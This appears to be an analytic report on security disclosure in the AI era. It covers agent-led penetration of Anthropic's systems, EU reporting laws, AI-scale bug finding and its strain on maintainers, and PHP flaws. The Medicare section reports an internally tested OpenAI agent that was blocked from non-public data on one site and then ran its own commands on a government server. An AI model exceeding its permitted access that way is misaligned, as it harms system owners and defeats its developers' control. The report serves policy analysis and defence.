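In early October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had reached Anthropic's internal data and messages. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* describes the work as authorized testing because Cathedral took part in Anthropic's program for outside researchers. Cathedral's staff tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

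The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems that held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

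Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral wrote that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice, as Inc. Russia reports. These statements do not contradict each other, since a tester can open very few files and still leave some of them out of the report. Checking what Cathedral did would require the logs, which the two companies hold.

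Anthropic could allow outsiders to test its own accounts and settings, but it could not waive the rights of the software vendors whose products had the flaws. HackerOne's standard safe harbor would not have bound those vendors either. Cathedral notified them, and Anthropic kept the affected services offline until the vendors confirmed the fixes. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

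By the usual measures, disclosure worked. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. It is less clear whether Cathedral needed to go so far. One harmless record is enough to prove that outsiders can get in, and salaries and private messages add little to that proof. Defenders of deeper testing would reply that a company may dismiss a single record as trivial, and that the most useful finding was the path from a sales tool to messages about unreleased models.

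Cathedral also had reasons to want an impressive result. It sells security services, three federal agencies had recently given it contracts, and its report circulated within the government. These interests alone don't disqualify Cathedral, since Aim Security also had a business to promote when it found EchoLeak. Anthropic had a reason to play the breach down because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

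A better rule could require testers who use agents to keep a complete log of every action and hand it over with the report, regardless of their motives. A human tester can decide to stop after the first record, but an agent may open hundreds of files before anyone looks. With such a log, either Anthropic or Cathedral could have shown whether Cathedral left anything out, and exactly what.

### Europe's 24-hour clock

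The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, has required manufacturers since September 11, 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Severe incidents include an attacker taking over the channel that delivers a product's updates.

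A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, so none is due while there is no remedy. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

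The company files one report, which goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. Companies must also tell affected users, and in some cases all users. According to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*, failing to report or reporting late can cost up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty also covers companies outside the EU that sell there, and products sold before the law took effect.

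Whether the Act covers an AI product depends on how people receive it. Software that users download and run is in scope, so Claude Code appears to be covered. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) adds that a product includes any remote processing it needs for one of its functions. A chatbot's phone app cannot answer without the model on the company's servers, so on that wording the servers count as part of the app. A chatbot that people can reach only through a website may fall outside the law, but this matters less because the large developers all offer apps.

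The trigger for reporting limits the law more than its product coverage does. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* notes that a previously unknown flaw with no evidence of malicious use does not have to be reported. Microsoft believed that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and no one is known to have stolen anything through Claude Code's broken sandbox, so the Act would probably not have required a report in either case, even if it had applied at the time. A jailbreak that gets a model to describe a weapon also fits the trigger badly, since the user does not break into anyone's data.

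The reporting period begins when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, that exploitation has occurred. A company that searches its logs carefully will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't look. Gaps in logs, like those in Copilot's, could also keep a company from learning of an event it would have had to report.

The reporting website opened on time, but ENISA published its address and user manual only the day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that companies' software could not file reports automatically in the first version, so staff had to type each one into a form. Choosing the wrong national team can invalidate a report. ENISA upgraded the site on November 4 but has postponed voluntary reports, including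 those of near misses, to a later phase with no set date. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says its first report on trends is due within 24 months of the start of reporting, so the public may wait until September 2028 for evidence that the duty helps.

### Does early reporting create a store of unfixed flaws?

More than 50 security specialists raised this objection in an open letter in October 2023, while the law was still a draft. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies or criminals could steal and the agencies themselves might use for surveillance. The specialists wanted companies to report flaws only after a fix existed, and the law to bar governments from exploiting what they learned.

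Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that the rule may help the state collect flaws to use in its own attacks.

The European law asks for much less. It covers only flaws that an attacker is already using, so keeping them secret would not hide them from every criminal. The first warning about a vulnerability need only list the countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, the national team can delay sharing a report with other countries or withhold it from them, including at the manufacturer's request. If the manufacturer marks one of the legal grounds for secrecy, ENISA at first receives only partial information.

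This reply answers most of the objection, but a flaw known to one criminal group becomes more dangerous when a hundred others learn of it. If each of 27 national teams had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking any given report, the chance of a leak somewhere would be about 2.7 percent per report and about 74 percent over 50 reports. The leak rate is invented, but the calculation shows why delayed sharing should be routine for unfixed flaws with serious consequences. One of the legal grounds for delay also protects a member state's own essential interests, which may differ from those of users.

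The safest course for a company under the Act is to send little technical detail until a fix is ready. The 72-hour notification covers the general nature of the flaw and the steps users can take. Those steps are more useful to defenders than working attack code, and less useful to anyone who steals them.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties focus on attacks, while those in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act cover harm whether or not anyone attacked the system. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 as a sign that governments are beginning to make incident reporting compulsory.

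| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine |
| What they report | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
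| First deadline | 24 hours | 15 days in most cases, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches |
| Who receives the report | A national incident response team and ENISA | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |

A recruiter found that hidden text in a résumé could raise an applicant's rank. The first law might apply if criminals exploited this trick in an installed hiring product. The second might apply if the product rejected women because of their sex and nobody had attacked it. Neither law would apply if researchers only showed that either could happen.

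Article 73 of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for most of them, which would leave Article 73 with little to cover until then. Article 73 also does not cover most general chatbots. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

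### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After another agency's site blocked its access to non-public data, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare server. It read program files and settings and created a small test file.

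Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath of the breach using nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

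The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

OpenAI in effect used coordinated vulnerability disclosure when it wrote privately to the published address, described the flaw and offered evidence. That would have been exemplary for an outside researcher who had found a weakness and stopped there. But OpenAI was also reporting an incident that its own agent had caused, and the government needed to know quickly whether the agent had taken data or reached anything else. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the defence minister explained that the portal held only aggregated figures (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls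 OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

No law required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell a victim, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia already requires firms to disclose intrusions within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). That rule applies to the organization that was breached, and Services Australia had not noticed this breach.

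The European laws would have done little better. The flaw was in the government's portal, not in an OpenAI product, and the agent was being tested internally. Article 73 would not have applied either, because the agent was not a high-risk system and the breach caused none of the listed harms.

A 72-hour duty on the company whose agent broke in would have changed one part of the delay.

| Period | Days | Effect of a 72-hour duty |
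|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | 54 | None |
| Internal record to the email | 29 | Cut to 3 |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 | None, unless the rule also named a contact who must respond |

The duty would have removed 26 of 92 days, counting from August 12. The reduction might have been smaller if the law, like the Cyber Resilience Act, allowed time for an initial assessment. The flaw would still have been open for almost two months before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. Even so, 26 days matter when anyone who finds the right request can send commands to the server.

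On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the case. It plans to create a new AI safety regulator and require reporting of cyber incidents and of AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027 but has not settled the length of the reporting period. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a proposed "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm.

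That offence addresses a difference in how the law treats human and AI intruders. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told TimesLIVE that Australia would prosecute people who did such hacking. Yet HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the breach had broken no current law, and that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University, argued to Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. Those laws are difficult to apply when no person chose to break in. The proposed offence would instead depend on what the company did to prevent the break-in.

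Companies might hide incidents if a prompt report led straight to a fine. Under the government's plan, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. A parliamentary committee recommended barring regulators from using information in compulsory reports to impose penalties, while still letting them investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This safe harbor for developers, like one for researchers, should cover only those who disclose everything they did.

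The committee also wants AI companies to monitor actively for risks. This proposal is the most relevant to the first 54 days, when OpenAI had nothing to report because it had not yet looked.

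## Project Glasswing: more flaws found than fixed

OpenAI reported the Medicare breach late partly because the company took almost two months to notice it. Anthropic has had the opposite problem in 2026, because its models find flaws in other people's software much faster than anyone can check, report or repair them.

Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their own products before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

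The partners found far more flaws than Anthropic's own scans, but outsiders can't check the partners' results because there is no public list of them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, while Anthropic's open-source scanning found 5,500 between April and October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The partners' agreements originally included confidentiality terms, but Anthropic relaxed them in May so that partners could warn other companies, governments and the press, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*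 reported. Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source work.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Claude first produces candidates, which are crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has checked. Anthropic passes some of them to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other findings straight to the maintainer without this independent check. Anthropic (2026) tracks both routes on a public dashboard, which showed these figures on November 2, 2026:

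| Step | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid by the firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
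| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of all reports, 1.7% of candidates |

Fewer than a third of the 6,009 findings that the firms confirmed as valid reached a maintainer as a reviewed report. Comparing the 5,087 total reports with those findings gives a misleading 85 percent, because 3,225 of the reports never went through the firms. Of the 4,147 confirmed findings not sent as reviewed reports, some turned out to be known already or not worth fixing, and Anthropic may have sent others directly. Anthropic also acknowledges holding back many confirmed bugs for lack of capacity.

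Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and the firms doing it are falling behind. On October 8, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Over the next 25 days, Claude added roughly 20 candidates for each one the firms reviewed. More reviewers alone would not solve the problem, because there is also a backlog of confirmed findings that no one has reported yet.

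Direct reports leave maintainers to check the findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, says maintainers had asked for these reports. The November dashboard describes direct reporting more broadly, as a separate route that Anthropic also uses when maintainers ask for unchecked findings, and warns that these reports may contain false positives. Anthropic's policy for flaws that Claude finds says that reports generally reflect findings a human researcher has confirmed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026), the policy doesn't cover findings that no person has reviewed. The new publication deadlines therefore won't apply to them.

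### What changed between May and November

Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the dashboard's first totals to a security mailing list. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) also pointed out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means Anthropic has reported a flaw to the maintainers, not to the public.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
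| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, the totals grew by about 21 reports and three patches a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

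Maintainers received more reports than the dashboard counts. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November because the company found that many reports duplicated its own earlier ones and stopped counting them. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. If the November figure of 3,225 counts the same thing, about a third of the reports sent by October were duplicates or withdrawn findings, which maintainers probably still had to read.

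### Anthropic's reasons for the low count

In May, Anthropic said that most reports were still early in the 90-day period it gives maintainers. That was a good explanation for the low number of fixes then, but every report in the May total had passed 90 days by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, only 39 percent would have been fixed by November. If a quarter of the May reports were duplicates, the maximum would be a little over half. The vendors that Project Zero reports to, mostly companies with paid security staff, fixed 84 percent within 90 days.

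Anthropic also believes it misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory and Anthropic has to search for the change using Claude. This is plausible, although Anthropic has not estimated how many it misses. A missing advisory may also mean that the maintainers didn't consider the bug a vulnerability, since they rarely write advisories for such bugs.

The best-supported explanation for the gap is that maintainers are overloaded. Several told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic reported that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include patched bugs, so it is weak evidence about the thousands still unpatched.

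Organizations that own their code and have paid staff have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, compared with 97 patches in open-source projects by the same date. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers and to the extra steps of coordinated disclosure.

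The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, but systems can remain vulnerable after that. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a Linux kernel flaw, reported by Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, that can let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. Kernel developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but on October 31 Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used Linux distributions, still listed their systems as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accept the kind of connection involved, and had already seen scans that seemed to be looking for the flaw.

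### A public ledger of sealed findings

Anthropic wants to prove what it has found without telling attackers where to look. It does this with a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backward from the string to the document or write a second document with the same string.

For each finding, Anthropic writes a document d containing the project, the location of the bug, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings so far, and a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the bug. It computes

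c = H(d),

where H is the hash function SHA-3-512, and publishes c in a ledger. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes d. Anyone can then compute H(d) and compare the result with c. If Anthropic had changed so much as one severity rating in the document, the two would not match.

Anthropic reveals the rest in stages. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer about a bug, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Afterwards it also shows the finding's status, severity and discovery date. The project's name and the type of bug stay hidden until the disclosure period ends. An attacker reading the ledger today could learn how many serious bugs are pending, but not which programs have them.

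The hashes are weaker evidence of timing. The date beside each one comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. According to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by September, both times in bulk. To check whether Anthropic had a finding in June, an outsider therefore needs a copy of the ledger saved in June.

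When Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the finding stays sealed, so outsiders can't see what was wrong with it. They can still count the withdrawals, because the hashes stay on the ledger. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has done so repeatedly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in Garrity's November count, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn, together 28 percent of the ledger.

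Garrity also found that the ledger and the dashboard give different totals for fixed flaws. In September the dashboard showed 421 patched findings and the ledger showed 202 fixed. By November the figures were 629 and 217. Some of the difference could come from Anthropic's practice of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. However, that wait should have ended by late October for the 421 patches in the September total, and the ledger gained only 15 fixed entries between September and November. Anthropic may have extended many of the waiting periods or fallen behind in updating the ledger. It had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions when the article appeared.

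Anthropic has corrected at least one gap. In June, VulnCheck (2026) noticed that the ledger left out the only CVE identifier in the project's launch announcement, which was for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The November dashboard lists that identifier.

### What counts as a true positive

Garrity doubts the firms' 94.2 percent approval rate on the dashboard because so many entries are duplicates or withdrawn. The numbers can be reconciled, because the rate covers only findings that a firm reviewed, while the ledger also includes direct reports. Anthropic also counts a finding as a true positive if someone had already reported the bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the code. The rate reflects only the firms' judgment, since maintainers assess a finding after they receive a report. Anthropic calls the rate just one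 proxy for impact and recommends the number of patches as a more reliable one.

Anthropic's explanation of the rate also uses "real bug" and "real vulnerability" interchangeably. A scan of curl shows why the difference matters. Curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data, with an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and almost everything else that goes online. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code in May. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and concluded that three were false alarms about documented behavior, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

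Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy bugs were gone, but many harder ones remained. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities found in a community effort after the scan, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). The single finding in May therefore reflected the limits of that scan more than the security of curl.

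In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request and leaves them to check the findings. Curl enrolled, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three did not describe bugs, and one was completely wrong, with advice that would have created the flaw it warned about.

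So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 percent, identified a real problem, which is close to the outside firms' rate, but only 11 percent identified a vulnerability. The 11 percent probably doesn't hold for open source in general, because curl is unusually well tested and had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and no firm had reviewed these reports. Still, the same findings can look excellent or poor depending on whether one counts bugs or vulnerabilities.

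A count of flaws also doesn't show how much a single one can matter. On September 15 Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the scanner before its public launch, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. An attack would be difficult, since it needs an upload of roughly the right size and a particular arrangement of memory, but Stenberg called the flaw one of curl's worst in a long time. The team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would also fix 21 less serious flaws.

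Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the whole project in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost nothing, suspected "something fishy" in the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which is hard to confirm or refute from unpublished data. Anthropic has since published details of many fixed flaws, and the direct reports and the loose definition of a true positive explain some of what looked odd. But the gap between the dashboard and the ledger is still unexplained, which supports Schneier's complaint. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer large numbers, because it was planning to sell shares.

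### Whose severity rating?

Garrity's September analysis found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same findings.

This overstates how often Claude exaggerates. As of May, it had rated only 27 percent of all its candidates high or critical (6,202 of 23,019). Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so those with two ratings are mostly ones that Claude rated highly. When a second person re-rates only the items that scored highest on any imperfect rating, the new scores will usually be lower.

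The outside firms' ratings help show how much of the gap is real. By May the firms had judged 1,587 of Claude's high or critical findings to be valid and agreed with Claude's severity rating for 1,094 of those, or 69 percent. In Garrity's comparison, maintainers agreed with at most 56 percent of Claude's high ratings (51.3 divided by 91.5). So maintainers seem to have disagreed with Claude more often than the firms did. Maintainers know best how people use their code, but they may also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

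The disagreement will matter more from January, when Anthropic's new deadlines will give maintainers 15 fewer days for high and critical flaws than for others. When ratings differ, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's, which is the right rule. But it helps only maintainers who reply, and the busiest volunteers, who most need the extra 15 days, are the least likely to argue for them. On the November dashboard, 1,452 reports had no acknowledgment.

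Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. In November it also gave maintainers 30 more days to fix serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day deadline. Hutchins, commenting in ITPro on Project Zero's similar cuts, predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

### From bad reports to too many good ones

Anthropic is only one of many senders of vulnerability reports. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that curl had run a bug bounty since April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then people began submitting reports made up by a language model. Sims (2026) reports in the TechSpot article *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that the share of submissions describing a real vulnerability fell from more than 15 percent to below 5 percent by 2025. At 5 percent, volunteers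 check 20 reports for every flaw they find.

Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty, according to a talk summarized by LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Curl added a question about AI use to its form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough, and the bounty ended on January 31, 2026.

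The invented reports had practically disappeared by spring. Ending the payments removed a reason to send them, but the models improved at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Even so, by late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, and most were detailed and accurate. Stenberg, already working 50-hour weeks, started working more, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May.

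An accurate report takes longer to handle than a false one. Someone has to verify it, write the patch, work out which old versions are affected and draft an advisory. The curl project considered ignoring minor vulnerabilities, but under the CVE program's appeal process someone else could still assign them identifiers.

Since October 26, curl has instead asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Over 90 percent of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so curl has given up coordinated disclosure for most of what it receives. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit flaws. In return, anyone can check the severity, propose a fix or look for similar mistakes before the release. This seems reasonable for flaws this minor, particularly if other people are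 finding the same ones at the same time, but it depends on volunteers helping.

Large companies have tried other ways of limiting the flow of reports. Sims reports that Apple capped the number a researcher can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the cap must wait 30 days before filing again, although they can request a higher limit. Bynario, a security company of seven people, reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In three weeks of 2026, it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws. When it tried to report five of them, the cap initially blocked the reports, including one for a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac and was worth up to $200,000 on the black market. A limit per person reduces spam, but it has the greatest effect on the people who find the most flaws. A limit that rose with each researcher's record of valid reports would avoid most of this problem.

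GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bug bounty into a public and a private program in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, TechRadar).

Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. Google did not say how much the total number of reports grew, so the rediscovery rate cannot be calculated from the duplicate count. In response to the increase, Google will automatically publish reports submitted on or after December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix and seven since the reward. Researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits, and reports from special events with unreleased products are exempt.

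Google hopes that researchers and AI agents will learn from good examples. The rule also lets others with a similar weakness hear about serious flaws without waiting for the finder to write an article. It probably won't do much about duplicates, because most of them are likely to involve easier flaws that fall below the $10,000 line.

### OpenAI's Patch the Planet

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), announced on June 22, is a similar program with a different division of labor. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits first ask a project's maintainers what help they want, which may be finding bugs, writing patches or improving automatic testing. Trail of Bits engineers then use OpenAI's models to search the code, and an engineer checks every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. The engineers remove duplicates, reassess the severity and submit patches in the project's preferred form.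 Maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

One of the program's tools takes a past vulnerability (a CVE), works out the underlying mistake and searches a project for other places where it might occur. Other AI agents then try to reject each result as a false alarm or a duplicate, and the strongest go to an engineer. The engineers also leave the maintainers with aids such as extra tests and fuzzers, which are programs that feed software odd inputs until it crashes. Trail of Bits built one such testing setup in less than a day and estimated that it would normally take several weeks.

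Curl, Python and the Go programming language were among the first participants. By the time of the announcement, engineers had worked on 19 projects, identified hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches. The program also uncovered the PHP flaws that led to a worldwide emergency in October.

Patch the Planet spares maintainers the work that Anthropic creates by reporting flaws to them directly, but the two programs' results are hard to compare. No one can calculate a patch rate from "hundreds" and "dozens," and OpenAI has no public ledger like the one that lets outsiders criticize Anthropic's record in detail. Anthropic's program is also much larger, with findings sent to 680 projects, about 36 times as many as Patch the Planet covers. Working closely with all of them would take far more engineers than the six firms have supplied so far.

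Anthropic's proposed patches are not always ready to use. A few of the patches for the 45 curl reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read the long report and write the fix. Patches from an engineer who has already talked to the maintainers are probably more useful, though nobody has measured the difference.

The companies also disagree about deadlines. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every report about someone else's software. OpenAI sets no deadline and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, unless attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer does not respond or act. OpenAI called this a deliberately "developer-friendly" position. It suits overloaded volunteers who are already working through a queue, but a deadline makes more sense for a company that is putting off a repair,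 because it pushes the company to hurry.

OpenAI may soon share Anthropic's problem of finding more flaws than get fixed. Hackaday reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 2,300 candidate bugs in a ten-day scan of the Linux kernel in October and reproduced 1,700 of them. It also wrote 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The scan cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit. OpenAI is reporting the bugs with patches, starting with the most critical. During the scan, other contributors patched more than 100 kernel bugs of the same kind and discussed about 300 more in public, so some of OpenAI's reports will probably be out of date when they arrive.

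The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to secure open source by finding flaws will probably fail if they ignore a project's ability to respond. Anthropic has begun working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers sort reports. Stenberg wants companies that build products on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers to share the work, but he does not expect many to do so.

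## The PHP flaws of 2026: a worldwide coordinated repair

About 70 percent of websites run on PHP, a free programming language for building web pages. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind it, has one full-time employee, executive director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. In 2026 this group had to repair two flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server, while security firms, cloud companies and governments waited for the fix. The repair stayed secret for about ten weeks, then the secrecy broke down within a day.

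### A bug that nobody knew how to exploit

On the day of the fix, the PHP Foundation published a history of the flaws, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*. The Japanese technology site @IT (2026) retells it chronologically, starting with a 2024 audit of PHP's source code. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid the security firm Quarkslab for two months of work. The budget limited the audit to the most critical parts of the code (PHP Foundation, *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, 2025).

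While repairing the flaws Quarkslab had found, a PHP developer under contract noticed another. PHP limits the memory each web request can use. When a request reaches the limit, PHP stops what it is doing and jumps straight to its cleanup code. If it was partway through adding an item to a list, the half-built item stays in memory, and the cleanup code treats it as complete. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that an attacker who sends just the right content in a request can use this mistake to run code on the server.

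On servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server, an attacker could exploit the first flaw with one request and no login. The attack ran before any of the website's own code, so writing that code carefully gave no protection. In the second, related flaw, PHP could keep using a reference to memory it had already freed after a fatal error, and a later request could reach that memory. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

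In 2024 nobody had found a way to attack PHP through the memory problem, so the security team worked on clearer problems first. Each proposed fix also risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to crash, or forcing outside extension developers to change their code. The team could not reach a consensus, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation has since called this an organizational failure. According to Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*, the team plans to decide by majority in future and to involve the Foundation's leaders earlier in difficult cases.

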